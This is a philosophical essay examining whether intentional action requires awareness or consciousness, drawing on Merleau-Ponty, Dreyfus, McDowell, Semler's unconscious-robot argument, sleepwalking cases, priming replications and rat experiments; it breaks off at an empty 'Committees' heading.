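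But the rule governs his running only because he has decided to go for the ball. If a teammate calls for it, he can stop running, whereas he can't stop his pupils from narrowing when he looks at a bright sky. He can also usually feel the adjustments, which are changes in the speed of his whole body, and could override them. On Burge's account this coordination makes the running his, and on Buehler's it is his because he keeps the goal in mind and directs his attention to the ball. Similarly, few English speakers could state the rule that puts "big" before "red" in "a big red ball", but when they use the right order, the speaking is still their own act.

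So the fielder guides the run, and the mechanism that sets his speed is part of how he does it. When he denies following the rule, he is wrong about his method, but he is still the one guiding the run. This is true even when he runs into a wall by following the rule. He steered himself there by going after the ball, although he didn't mean to hit the wall.

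## Turning a doorknob: habit and awareness of purpose

The fielder knows what he is running for, but a woman leaving a familiar room may turn the doorknob without being aware of why. She is thinking about something else, and if she thinks of the door at all, it is only after she has gone through it. Some philosophers conclude that she turned the knob without having any purpose in mind. Others reply that she had a purpose all along and could have stated it if anyone had asked.

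### Grasping and pointing

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in 1945 that people can know where something is in more than one way. Kelly explains the idea with a doorknob. A person might grasp the knob to go through the door, or point at it to identify it, perhaps to show a locksmith which knob is loose. Although her hand goes to much the same place each time, pointing draws on the kind of understanding she could also report, while grasping draws on her body's readiness to deal with the knob.

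Merleau-Ponty called this bodily way of being directed at things "motor intentionality". (Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or perception is about something, not for doing things on purpose.) His example was a typist, who has "knowledge in the hands" that she can use only by typing. Later evidence supports him. In a 2014 study by Kristy Snyder and colleagues, skilled typists could place only about 15 of the 26 letters on a blank keyboard, on average.

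Kelly argues that knowing an object's location is neither necessary nor sufficient for grasping it. By location he means a place on an objective map, which distinguishes the object from every other object in the universe. On a view he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, pointing at a mug identifies it by its objective location. To grasp the mug, a person only has to know where it is in relation to her own body, so knowing its objective location isn't necessary.

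Kelly uses the example of a mug superglued to a breakfast table to argue that a grasp is directed at a whole object and not just at a place. The mug is exactly where it was yesterday, but anyone who wants to drink from it must now prise it off first. A rubber ball in the same place would also need a different grip. Unlike pointing, which can be directed at the corner where a stolen table once stood, grasping requires the object to be there.

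Kelly shows that a grasp needn't use an objective map, but not that it uses no representation. A knob's position relative to someone's shoulder is still a location, and she needs information about it to reach the knob. People who think the brain represents the knob think it represents more than the location, since the hand also has to fit the knob's size and shape.

Kelly also thinks that nobody can separate the understanding in a grasp from the grasping and take different attitudes to it. By contrast, a woman can believe, doubt or hope the same thing, such as that the door is shut. D.F., who could post a card through a slot but not report the slot's angle, learned to begin posting, stop, and report the angle of her own hand. Kelly suspects that if someone then turned the slot, she would go on reporting the old angle, because she was describing her hand and not what had guided it. This may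 be right, but Kelly reports no test of it, and he is even more tentative in extending the claim to healthy people grasping doorknobs.

### The patient who could blow his nose

Merleau-Ponty relied heavily on the case of Johann Schneider, a German soldier. Jensen (2009), in *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider*, returns to the original reports. Schneider was a 24-year-old mineworker when mine splinters hit the back of his head in June 1915. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who studied him in Frankfurt, found that he could no longer recognise shapes by sight. Even with his eyes closed, he could generally perform habitual actions such as taking out his handkerchief and putting it to his nose. But when they blindfolded him and asked him to point to his nose, he couldn't do it in the ordinary, immediate way.

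Drawing a circle in the air was just as hard. Schneider first set his whole body moving, then narrowed the movement to his arm and waved it in lines and curves. When he recognised one of these as the beginning of a circle, he promptly completed it. Goldstein called movements made to order "abstract" and habitual ones "concrete".

Merleau-Ponty used Schneider's case to argue against the view that an intentional action is a mental representation of what to do, plus a body that carries it out. Jensen finds two arguments in his text. The first is that Schneider can reach his nose with a handkerchief even though he can't locate it in order to point to it. Representing its location therefore isn't necessary for reaching it, and the ability he has kept must be motor intentionality. The second is that Schneider has difficulty making a circle on request, although he understands the request and his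 limbs can make the movement. He must have lost motor intentionality, so a representation and a working body aren't sufficient for intentional action.

As Jensen says, following a 1964 footnote by Richard Zaner, the two conclusions can't both be true in the same sense. If Merleau-Ponty means only that Schneider has motor intentionality when he succeeds and lacks it when he fails, the notion explains nothing.

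Jensen also found that Merleau-Ponty misquotes Goldstein. Goldstein wrote that, to a healthy person, everyday movements seem to result from the situation and to happen independently of him. Merleau-Ponty attributes these words to Schneider, and Kelly repeats them as Schneider's report of "pure motor intentionality". Merleau-Ponty also left out a clause in which Goldstein says that he does become aware of his own initiative when he explicitly thinks about it. The omission leaves the impression that no such awareness was possible.

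Jensen would keep the argument from the circle and treat what Schneider retained as a reduced form of a normal ability. Schneider didn't recognise Goldstein's house when he walked past it unless he had set out to visit, whereas healthy people are usually aware of other things they might do. Mooney, however, in *Plasticity, motor intentionality and concrete movement in Merleau-Ponty*, thinks Schneider's difficulties suggest a way to broaden Merleau-Ponty's account of habitual movement. Some scientists distrust the case altogether. Georg Goldenberg argued that it came from researchers too fond of their theory and a patient eager to please, though Jensen replies that later patients with similar damage have traced shapes in the same way. Even if the reports are accurate, Schneider's use of his handkerchief is weak evidence about an uninjured woman turning a doorknob, since his habits may have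 been compensating for what he had lost.

### Coping without a goal in mind

Hubert Dreyfus turned Merleau-Ponty's idea into a general account of skill. He called a skilled person's smooth, unreflective activity "absorbed coping". His main opponent, Searle, held that every intentional action involves an intention in action. Dreyfus disputed this, along with the further claims that Gehrman and Schwenkler attribute to Searle in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*: that this state represents the agent's goal and causes her movement, that she experiences it as causing the movement, and that she can always say what she is doing without observing herself.

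In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus describes an expert tennis player whose arm seems to go up by itself as the ball arrives. The player feels a tension when her position is not quite right and moves to relieve it, without picturing the stroke that will relieve it. Dreyfus compares this to a soap film that becomes a sphere because each part responds to local forces, although nothing in the film represents a sphere. The comparison shows that a process can have a regular outcome without representing it, but it can't show how a player guides her arm, because a soap film doesn't guide itself in Frankfurt's sense.

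Dreyfus's real cases are more useful. Air Force psychologists found that instructor pilots did not scan their instruments in the order they taught beginners, although the instructors believed they did. Dreyfus and his brother had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The basketball player Larry Bird said he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment or so later.

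Like the fielders, the pilots were wrong about their method, but they knew that they were checking their instruments. Kaplan had little attention left for planning, but he had sat down to play chess and presumably knew that he was trying to win. Bird's remark describes a more extreme case, because he was unaware of the pass itself, but he surely knew that he was in a game.

Dreyfus came to accept something like this. In *Response to McDowell* (2007), he says that when someone eats dinner or goes for a walk, there is always an "I" who plans and starts the overall action, but she doesn't experience an "I" performing the smaller movements that contribute to it. When he is absorbed in leaving a room, he says, he takes account of the doorknob without seeing it *as* a doorknob, even implicitly. The movement is still his because he can stop it.

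This concession makes his view more plausible and much less radical. If the woman planned to leave the room, she has a purpose that turning the knob serves. Dreyfus and Searle then disagree about whether she also needs a separate representation of the turn. On Pacherie's account she does, but this representation is a motor intention, and she needn't be conscious of it. Dreyfus's descriptions of experience can't rule that out, because an unconscious representation wouldn't appear in them.

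### Concepts, and the "I" that acts

John McDowell, Dreyfus's other main opponent, agreed that skilled people don't stand back and deliberate. But he held that concepts still play a part in adult humans' unreflective perception and action, and that "in action there must always be an 'I do'". These concepts can be as specific as "too heavy for this job". According to *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010), the two men also agree on the importance of bodily skill and responding to what a particular situation offers.

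McDowell's evidence is that experts can answer questions about what they are doing and why. One example in the debate is Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason and Being-in-the-World*, McDowell says that when Knoblauch was playing well, he knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out, even if he wasn't attending to it. The reviewer objects that such answers are banal and don't explain why the player made that throw at that moment. The objection is fair if McDowell wants concepts to account for every detail of a skill, but a banal answer can still be a good statement of a purpose.

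Dreyfus replies that people's ability to think about what they are doing doesn't mean that such thought is involved whenever they act. Gehrman and Schwenkler quote Kelly's comparison to a child who believes that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time he looks. Similarly, someone who finds a purpose in mind whenever she checks can't conclude that it was there before she checked.

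Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, thinks that McDowell and Dreyfus both have too narrow an idea of the mind. Because they link it to concepts and reflection, McDowell has to find these in all adult action, and Dreyfus has to call absorbed action mindless. Zahavi also notes that Dreyfus wavers about whether absorbed coping involves any experience. Dreyfus sometimes describes a felt pull to act, but elsewhere he compares coping to flying along a radio beacon that gives a signal only when the plane strays, and says that "when the pilot is on the beam there is no experience at all". Zahavi asks what a description of the experience of coping could be about if that were so.

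Zahavi holds that any conscious experience includes a minimal awareness of itself. When someone feels a cold doorknob, the feeling is present to her in a way that it isn't to anyone else. She needn't think "I am feeling this", or have the concept of a feeling, so infants and many animals can have this kind of self-experience too. Zahavi finds the idea in Sartre, whom Dreyfus cites as an ally. Sartre held that consciousness is aware of itself before any reflection. When he wrote that there is no "I" when he is running after a streetcar, he meant by "I" the self that a person finds when she reflects.

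This describes absorbed activity better than either of the alternatives, since people can lose themselves in a game and still experience playing it. But Zahavi says that it applies only if absorbed coping is experiential and not just automatic, so his argument can't settle whether the woman felt the knob. Awareness of an experience also isn't the same as awareness of a purpose, since she might feel the cold metal and have no idea, for the moment, why she is leaving the room.

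### Driving to the old address

A habit is easiest to tell apart from a purpose when the two conflict. Suppose a man who moved house last week sets off from work for his new home. He stops at the lights, gives way to a cyclist, and pulls up outside his old house. In the 1970s, the psychologist James Reason had volunteers keep diaries of such slips. He found that they tend to happen during familiar routines, when people are preoccupied or distracted.

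Dreyfus has a good explanation of how this can happen. He says that someone who responds to each situation as he has learned to will achieve his past objectives, without needing to have them as goals now. The driver takes each turn because it was the right one for years. He ends up somewhere he had no current purpose of reaching, like Carruthers's man who goes upstairs for scissors and finds himself brushing his teeth.

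Dreyfus has a harder time explaining why the drive was a mistake. He thinks people start to monitor themselves when the brain compares their performance with how things went in the past and detects that something is wrong. But this drive went exactly as it had in the past. It was wrong only because the man had intended to go somewhere else. That intention must have lasted in some form throughout the drive, or he would have had nothing to be annoyed about when he arrived.

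Gehrman and Schwenkler try to defend Dreyfus with a similar example. On Monday a rested person drives smoothly to work. On Tuesday, tired and arguing with a spouse by voice text, the same person grinds the gears, brakes hard at a light, and remembers on reaching work that they had an appointment across town. Gehrman and Schwenkler argue that the two drives feel different and look different to a passenger, so we can tell expert action from autopilot without appealing to a represented goal. But Tuesday's drive is clumsy because of the details they chose. The man who drives to his old address could be relaxed, change gear perfectly and enjoy the trip, and his drive would still differ from a successful one because he meant to go somewhere else.

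The slip is a problem for McDowell too. If someone had asked the man at the last junction why he was turning left, he might well have said "I'm going home". That answer would have been prompt, sincere and true of the journey as a whole. But turning left wouldn't take him to his new home, so his purpose didn't explain the turn. He was intentionally driving home and, like Paul's driver who signals left without realising it, took one of the steps out of habit.

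### Attention in novices and experts

Dreyfus thinks that the best performers are not aware of what they are doing, and that such awareness would harm their performance. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007) he writes that monitoring an activity while performing it reduces an expert to competence at best. He later adds that even noticing that things are going well can break the flow.

The most often cited evidence for this kind of claim comes from Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002), who asked experienced golfers to putt in two conditions. In one, the golfers listened for a particular tone, which drew their attention away from the putt. In the other, they attended to their swing and said "stop" when they finished it. They putted more accurately when listening for the tone.

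The second experiment compared experienced footballers with novices as they dribbled a ball through a line of cones. In one condition, the players were distracted by having to listen for a target word in a list. In the other, they had to attend to the foot and say which side of it had last touched the ball. Novices did better when they attended to the foot. Experienced players did better when distracted if they were using their stronger right foot, but with the left foot they, like the novices, did better when they attended to it. Because the same people showed both patterns, this is good evidence that practice made the difference.

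Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, replied that experts often think about their actions and benefit from it. A footballer doesn't normally need to know which side of her foot touched the ball last, so having to report it may itself be distracting. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain similarly objected that the experiments used simple, predictable tasks that leave an expert with little to think about. On their account, automatic processes handle most of the details of a skilled action while the performer attends to strategy and to whatever is difficult or changing. A mountain biker, for example, can balance out of habit while she chooses a path through loose stones.

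Their account fits the experiments and what many experts say about themselves, though such reports are open to the same doubts as everyone else's. The experiments don't support Dreyfus's stronger claim. They show that attending to one part of a practised movement can make performance worse. Nobody tested whether a golfer putts worse because she is aware that she is trying to hole the ball, and it would be surprising if she did. Similarly, a woman turning a doorknob might fumble if she tried to monitor the angle of her wrist, but she wouldn't fumble just because she knew that she was going out.

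### Unaware, or aware and forgetful?

People mostly report absorbed action afterwards, so they may have been aware of what they were doing and then forgotten it. David Armstrong's example of a long-distance driver is the usual test case. After hours on the road at night, the driver "comes to" and realises he has driven for miles without being aware of it. Armstrong thought the driver must have perceived the road, or he would have crashed, but was not conscious of perceiving it. Daniel Dennett suggested that the driver was conscious all along and forgot each moment almost as soon as it passed.

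Forgetting on this scale does happen. Patients under the sedative midazolam may talk with their doctors and follow instructions, then remember none of it the next day. Neither remembering an action nor forgetting it shows whether a person was aware of it at the time. Kelly says that he sometimes seems to remember reaching for a doorknob even though he wasn't aware of it when he did it. He could be right, but he may have been dimly aware of reaching, or may now be imagining what he must have done. Sartre admitted that when he remembered running for the streetcar he couldn't help putting an "I" into the memory, although he believed there had been none in the experience. Zahavi's question for Dreyfus applies here too, since anyone who says that reflection falsifies an experience needs some other access to the experience to compare it with.

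An experimenter could reduce the problem by interrupting people while they are acting, for example by stopping a driver in a simulator at random moments and asking what was on his mind just before. The driver would have only a second or two to forget. If he regularly described the road, that would support Dennett's explanation, and if he regularly described only a daydream, that would support Armstrong's. But the question itself might make him aware of the road when he had not been before, and no interruption could detect awareness that he forgot quickly enough.

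Behaviour at the time is better evidence, because later forgetting can't change it. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues interrupted people who were reading and often caught their minds wandering before they had noticed it themselves. Readers whose minds had wandered also understood less of the text. If they had followed the text and merely forgotten doing so, they should have been able to use what they had just read. Similarly, an experimenter could change a sign on a driver's familiar route. A driver who takes the new diversion has used the sign, even if he remembers nothing about it an hour later, while one who drives past it probably wasn't taking it in.

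The drive to the old address provides this kind of evidence about purpose. At the last junction, the man's plan to go to the new house should have made him turn right, but he turned left. Forgetting the plan afterwards could not explain the wrong turn. The plan had slipped his mind, or at least had stopped affecting what he did, when he needed it. The long-distance driver reached the right town, so his purpose may have been active throughout, whether or not he was conscious of it.

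These tests mainly show whether information was available to control action, which is access in Block's sense. They can't establish that a driver who used the sign also experienced seeing it. Dennett would say there is no further fact to discover. Someone who disagrees has to admit that a very brief experience that left no memory and affected nothing would be undetectable.

### Is an answer to "Why?" enough?

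If someone asks the woman why she is turning the doorknob, she will probably say "I'm going out" at once. Whether this shows that she was aware of her purpose depends on what "aware" means. She may not have been thinking about going out until the question brought it to mind. But on the dispositional reading of access, she was aware of her purpose if the answer was ready for her to use, and in that sense people are aware of most of their purposes most of the time.

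An answer isn't enough, even for this modest kind of awareness. She might infer her purpose from the fact that she has her coat on, as a stranger could. And as the man at the junction shows, a sincere answer can state a purpose that had no influence on the movement. So she must answer without observation or inference, and the purpose she states must have been guiding her before anyone asked. Other people can check the second condition without asking her anything. If a friend calls out that the trip is cancelled and she lets go of the knob, she was turning it to go out. If she goes on through the door and stops in the hall, wondering what she is doing there, she probably turned the knob out of habit.

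## Whether intentional agency requires consciousness

The woman who stops in the hall, wondering what she is doing there, has lost track of her purpose, but she is awake and can see where she is. The fielder who can't describe his method is watching the ball. Cases like these can make consciousness seem unnecessary for agency. The argument for that conclusion runs like this:

1. People make many movements without being aware of making them.
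2. Some of these movements are self-guided, and some are steps in an intentional action.
3. So a person can guide a movement, or take a step in an intentional action, without being aware of it.
4. If an agent need not be aware of any particular movement, she need not be conscious at all.
5. So an agent could act intentionally without consciousness.

The first two premises are well supported, and the weak thesis, stated in the third line, follows from them. The argument reaches the strong thesis only through the fourth premise, which contains two mistakes. First, an agent who can do without awareness of any given movement may still need to be aware of some of them. Second, someone unaware of all her movements could still be conscious of other things, just as a driver who notices none of his gear changes can still see the road.

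A defender of the strong thesis has to show that a being that was never conscious could have whatever makes an action intentional. More examples of unnoticed movements won't show this, because the people in them are all conscious of something. The same is true of Pujols, the batter who seems to get a hit intentionally without knowing that he is getting one.

### A robot that feels nothing

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines engineers and philosophers building a robot with every capacity that a moral agent needs, but they can't give it phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still be a moral agent. Since moral agents must be able to act intentionally, she must also show that the robot could do so without consciousness.

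Her first example, the familiar case of a driver who isn't aware of every press of the brake, supports only the weak thesis. Her main argument starts from the standard theory, on which an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory makes the capacity for intentional action a matter of functional organisation, meaning which states cause which other states and movements. Semler goes through the three kinds of state in turn and argues that none needs to feel like anything.

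Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she takes her passport on a trip to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to have the belief. Semler adds that the most popular theories of belief don't mention experience. They identify a belief with an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour, or a state with the right causal relations to perception, behaviour and other states.

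Desire is a harder case, since wanting something often does have a feel. Semler prefers the view that a state is a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action. For example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she wants to write on it to share her knowledge, but neither desire has to feel like anything. Some philosophers instead define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things. This is an objection to theories that identify desire with pleasure, but not to theories that define desiring something as being disposed to enjoy it. On the latter theories, a being that couldn't enjoy anything would have no desires.

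Ambre's arm may feel heavy when she raises it, but Semler says her intention to raise it has no feel of its own. If intending is having a plan, it has more to do with working out how to achieve a goal than with experience.

Semler's conclusion covers only half of the strong thesis. She thinks it obvious that moral agency requires access consciousness, so her robot can use information to reason and to control what it does, and lacks only experience.

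### From some beliefs to all of them

Semler says she needs to show only that some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no consciousness. That is enough to refute anyone who thinks that every such state has a feel. But the robot must have all its beliefs and desires without ever having experienced anything, whereas Kaitlyn has conscious experiences. She learned about Switzerland by listening, reading or looking at maps, and she can bring the belief to mind whenever she likes. Perhaps it counts as a belief partly because of these links to her conscious life. Similarly, a banknote in a drawer is money, but it wouldn't be if nobody ever spent any.

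The theories of belief support Semler's view more than her examples do. If a belief is any state that plays a certain role, and experience is not part of that role, then anything with such a state has a belief. This argument doesn't rely on generalising from some beliefs to all. But it does depend on the theories being right, and her opponents think they leave out what makes a state about anything.

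Semler does discuss a similar objection, but only in connection with moral understanding. The people in her examples lack some particular experience, such as being a refugee, but they have plenty of others, so a critic can say that understanding requires at least a "kernel" of consciousness. She replies that a being without experience could get the same information in other ways, and that a small acquaintance with pain doesn't explain how people understand suffering very unlike their own. The first reply assumes that the robot can have information about something, in the sense in which a belief is about Switzerland, which the critic denies. The second has no counterpart for beliefs and desires in general, because the objection there isn't that people extrapolate from their own feelings.

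She also says that her argument shifts the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. Some of them have accepted it.

### Does thought depend on experience?

A frog snaps at a small dark thing moving across its view. A brain state caused the snap, but it is hard to say whether that state represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. These usually occur together where frogs live, so the state's causes and effects seem to fit every answer. W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about language. If a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, his behaviour may never settle whether he means a rabbit or a set of connected rabbit parts.

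Yet a person who thinks about a rabbit seems to know that she isn't thinking about a set of parts. In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that a thought's content can depend on what it is like to think it. On the stronger versions of this view, known as phenomenal intentionality, all content comes from experience, and unconscious states have content only through their relations to conscious ones. If that is right, Semler's robot would have states that make it move but aren't about anything. It couldn't want a marker or believe that there is one in the drawer, so it couldn't fetch one for a reason.

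Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by another route:

1. A mental state represents things under some aspects and not others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, if he doesn't know that they are the same.
2. Facts about behaviour and about neurons can't fully determine which aspect it is.
3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts about neurons.
4. So an unconscious state can represent something under an aspect only because it is the kind of state that could become conscious.

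Both views allow Kaitlyn to have an unfelt belief about Switzerland, because she has a conscious life that the belief can be related to. So Semler's examples aren't evidence against either view.

These views also have difficulties. If a rabbit and its connected parts look exactly alike, the experience of seeing them can't determine which one a person has in mind. For experience to settle this, there would have to be a distinctive experience of thinking "rabbit", and many philosophers can't find one when they introspect. The second premise of Searle's argument is doubtful. The man who wants water will ask for water and not for H₂O, and he will draw different conclusions from sentences containing "water" than from sentences containing "H₂O". A functionalist can say that such differences are all it takes to want something under one aspect.

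Searle's conclusion also depends on what "could become conscious" means. He allows that an unconscious belief is still a belief even if a brain injury prevents it from becoming conscious. But then he needs a principled reason for his view that the states guiding a hand don't represent anything. D.F.'s hand turned to match a slot whose angle she couldn't report, and her success is hard to explain unless something in her brain represented the angle. The claim that all content derives from experience is therefore less well supported than the claim that functional theories haven't yet explained content.

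### A subject with a point of view

Other philosophers start from the agent instead of her thoughts. Jennifer Hornsby (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, points out that moving one's finger doesn't feel like having somebody else make it move by stimulating one's nerves. She suggests that every conscious creature that does things may have an experience of acting, whether or not it acts for reasons. Helen Steward goes further and argues that an agent must be a centre of some form of subjectivity, as well as having a body that it can move and some simple mental states.

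On such accounts, a reason has to be a reason *for* someone. Thirst gives a person a reason to get up because being thirsty is bad from her point of view. If nothing is ever better or worse from the robot's point of view, we may describe it as pursuing goals, but those goals are ours or its designer's. Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) also mentions plausible views on which autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness, although autonomy is usually a more demanding notion than intentional action.

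An agent's "point of view" can mean that it represents the world in relation to itself, so that the cup is on *its* left and *its* battery is low, or that there is something it is like to be the agent. Acting seems to require the first, since a creature that knew where everything was except itself wouldn't know which way to move. Showing that acting also requires the second takes a further argument. Semler notes that Miguel Ángel Sebastián, who thinks moral agents need first-personal representations, leaves open whether those require phenomenal consciousness. It is harder to say whether things can matter to a being that doesn't feel, and people who disagree may have different ideas of what mattering is.

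### What consciousness adds to control

Neil Levy's argument is about control, so it doesn't depend on a theory of content. In a book that the University of Oxford's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* summarises, he adopts global workspace theory and argues roughly as follows:

1. The brain contains many specialised systems, each of which deals with a limited range of information.
2. Information that stays unconscious influences only some of these systems.
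3. Conscious information reaches all of them, including those that hold the person's values and long-term plans.
4. So a person can adjust an action to everything that bears on it only if she is conscious of the relevant facts.

According to *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon*, Levy accepts that unconscious states affect behaviour, but claims that they do so differently from conscious states and that this difference affects how much control the agent has. He concludes that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance.

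Chandra Sripada disputes the fourth step, because he denies that flexible control requires integration across the whole mind. A 2011 study by Liad Mudrik and colleagues challenged the second step, reporting evidence that people can integrate an object with its background in a picture they aren't aware of seeing. This would mean that integration can happen without consciousness. But another laboratory couldn't reproduce the result, and Mudrik later helped to show that a similar finding doesn't hold up.

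Even if Levy is right, he hasn't shown that agents need experience. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, explains that Levy thinks moral responsibility requires access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness, though Madva disagrees with him. Levy and Semler are therefore closer than they first appear. Both would accept an agent that felt nothing, but both would require it to have some information available for general use.

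Peter Carruthers and Matt King hold that people are never conscious of their beliefs, desires and intentions, only of things such as perceptions and inner speech. In *A role for consciousness after all*, Levy replies that their evidence needn't worry philosophers who connect consciousness with responsibility. If Carruthers and King were right, every intentional action would have unconscious attitudes behind it. But the people with those attitudes would still be conscious of their perceptions and inner speech, so the strong thesis wouldn't follow.

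### Sleepwalkers

Levy's main example is Kenneth Parks, who lived near Toronto. One night in May 1987, Parks fell asleep, then got up and drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home, where he stabbed his mother-in-law to death and choked his father-in-law unconscious. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people. Medical witnesses testified that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and in *R v Parks* (1992) the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal because a sleepwalker's movements are not voluntary in the legal sense.

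Levy thinks that Parks was running through learned action scripts and his behaviour was complex but not flexible. In a passage that the philosopher Caruso quotes, Levy says Parks was "not conscious that he is stabbing an innocent person", nor that she was begging him to stop. Caruso and Levy agree that Parks was not directly responsible.

"Not flexible" needs some qualification. Nobody can drive 23 kilometres by repeating a fixed series of movements, because the car drifts, the road bends and other vehicles get in the way. Parks must have adjusted his steering to what was in front of him, and by Frankfurt's standard he was guiding the car. But he failed to respond to a fact that should have made him stop altogether. He seems to have controlled his actions well within a routine but very poorly when something called for him to abandon it.

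Most sleepwalkers do far less. According to *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, they typically get up, walk through the house with a fixed gaze, perhaps go to the toilet, and return to bed. If someone speaks to them, they give brief answers that usually make no sense. A few take long car journeys or write short, garbled e-mails. Most of this behaviour is automatic and prompted by things around them, but they also make primitive decisions and begin new sequences of action. A sleepwalker who goes to the toilet is a better candidate for intentional action than Parks, because going to the toilet serves a need, whereas Parks had no known reason to attack anyone.

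It isn't certain that sleepwalkers are unconscious. *While You Were Sleepwalking* reports that Parks remembered nothing, but he might have had experiences and forgotten them. When Delphine Oudiette and colleagues interviewed adult patients in 2009, about seven in ten remembered something dreamlike from at least one episode of sleepwalking or night terrors. In a brain scan of one patient during an episode, large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex were less active than usual, while the thalamus and part of the cingulate cortex were active. This suggests that he could reason very little, which would reduce access, but it doesn't show whether he felt anything.

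### Seizures

Epileptic automatisms raise the same questions. Most are simple movements, such as smacking the lips or picking at clothes, but Penfield's patients did more. One who had a seizure while driving home from work might later find out that he had gone through a red light. Like Parks, he could keep a car on the road but couldn't respond to a reason to stop it. In 1995, Alois Ebner and colleagues described patients who made the usual automatic movements during a seizure but could still respond when someone spoke to them. So the movements alone don't prove that a patient is unconscious.

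These cases are hard to use in defence of the strong thesis. The more flexibly a sleepwalker or patient behaves, the more reason there is to call his behaviour intentional, but also to think that he has access to his surroundings and perhaps experiences them. If he behaves rigidly, he may well be unconscious, but then it is doubtful whether he is acting for a reason. A convincing case would need both flexible, purposeful behaviour and independent evidence that experience was absent, and nobody knows how to get that evidence.

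### Goals that people don't know they have

In the 1990s and 2000s, many psychologists thought they had found a purer kind of unconscious agency in healthy people. They gave participants an incidental cue, or prime, and measured what the participants did next. In the best-known study, from 1996, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences, and those whose sentences included words associated with old age walked away more slowly. In a later experiment, people who had found words such as "win" and "achieve" in a puzzle did better at further puzzles. Bargh concluded that the words had given them a goal of doing well, which they pursued without knowing it.

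Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found that people walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues found in two experiments that words about achievement did not improve people's performance.

Researchers who pool the studies still find an effect. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On priming action*, combined 352 effects of words related to actions or goals and got an average of about 0.35 standard deviations. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 862 effects from 351 studies, including studies with primes such as money or God that don't name any behaviour, and got 0.37. They also found that primes which name a behaviour had less effect when people valued the behaviour less. We would expect this if the primes worked by activating goals, since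 a mere association between a word and a movement need not weaken when the behaviour loses its value.

But an average can't be more reliable than the studies in it, and journals have tended to publish positive results. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* by looking only at close replications, of which they found 70.

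| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the original researchers | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Defenders of priming say the effects are delicate and depend on conditions that outsiders may not know how to recreate. That might explain a few failures, but it doesn't plausibly explain why all 52 attempts failed.

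The studies that Dai and colleagues pooled are also a poor test of unconscious influence. Replicability-Index's *Priming* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that about 84% of the effects came from primes that participants could see. It also reports that only three of the 224 reports mentioned preregistration (fixing the research plan in advance), and that the average effect in preregistered studies was close to zero. Three reports are too few to prove much, but their results are consistent with the independent replications. There is currently no good reason to believe that a passing word can reliably make an adult pursue a goal without her knowledge.

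Even if the participants had a hidden goal of doing well, this would give the strong thesis little support. They were awake and had agreed to do a puzzle, and the goal would only have changed how hard they worked at it. Like Davidson's cook, they would have been unaware of one of their purposes.

### Infants and rats

When a two-month-old's ankle is tied by a ribbon to a mobile, so that kicking moves it, she soon learns to kick more often. Whether she kicks intentionally depends on what it takes to have a belief or desire. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, so on his view she doesn't act for reasons yet. Semler counts toddlers as agents, though not moral agents, because they can act but lack moral concepts.

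Experiments on rats test more exactly whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When these rats could press the lever again, but no longer got pellets for it, they pressed it less than the others. They can't have learned this from pressing the lever, which had never led to anything unpleasant. They seem to have combined the information that pressing brings pellets with a new dislike of pellets, much as a person combines a belief and a desire. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing regardless, which looks like a habit.

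On a functional account, this is fairly good evidence of intentional action in a simple form. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that what makes something an agent is its ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions, and the rats appear to have that ability. Bacteria probably don't, although the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a "minimal agency" that includes them because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and keep themselves alive.

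A later finding complicates the functional account. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats that had been ill once after eating a food kept working for it as hard as before, unless they had since tasted it again. (The rats in the earlier experiment had tasted it again, because they went through several rounds of eating and illness.) Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the rat has to feel disgust at the taste before the food loses its value as a goal. If so, animals like rats acquire goals worth acting for through experience. The experiment shows that the rat must taste the food again, but not that it must consciously feel anything when it does, since an unconscious reaction to the taste could have the same effect. Still, the suggestion gives experience a specific role in producing intentional action, which most arguments that agency requires consciousness fail to do.

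Infants and rats cast doubt on the idea that intentional action requires language or reflection on one's own reasons. However, they cannot support the strong thesis, because most researchers think that both are probably conscious.

### Committees

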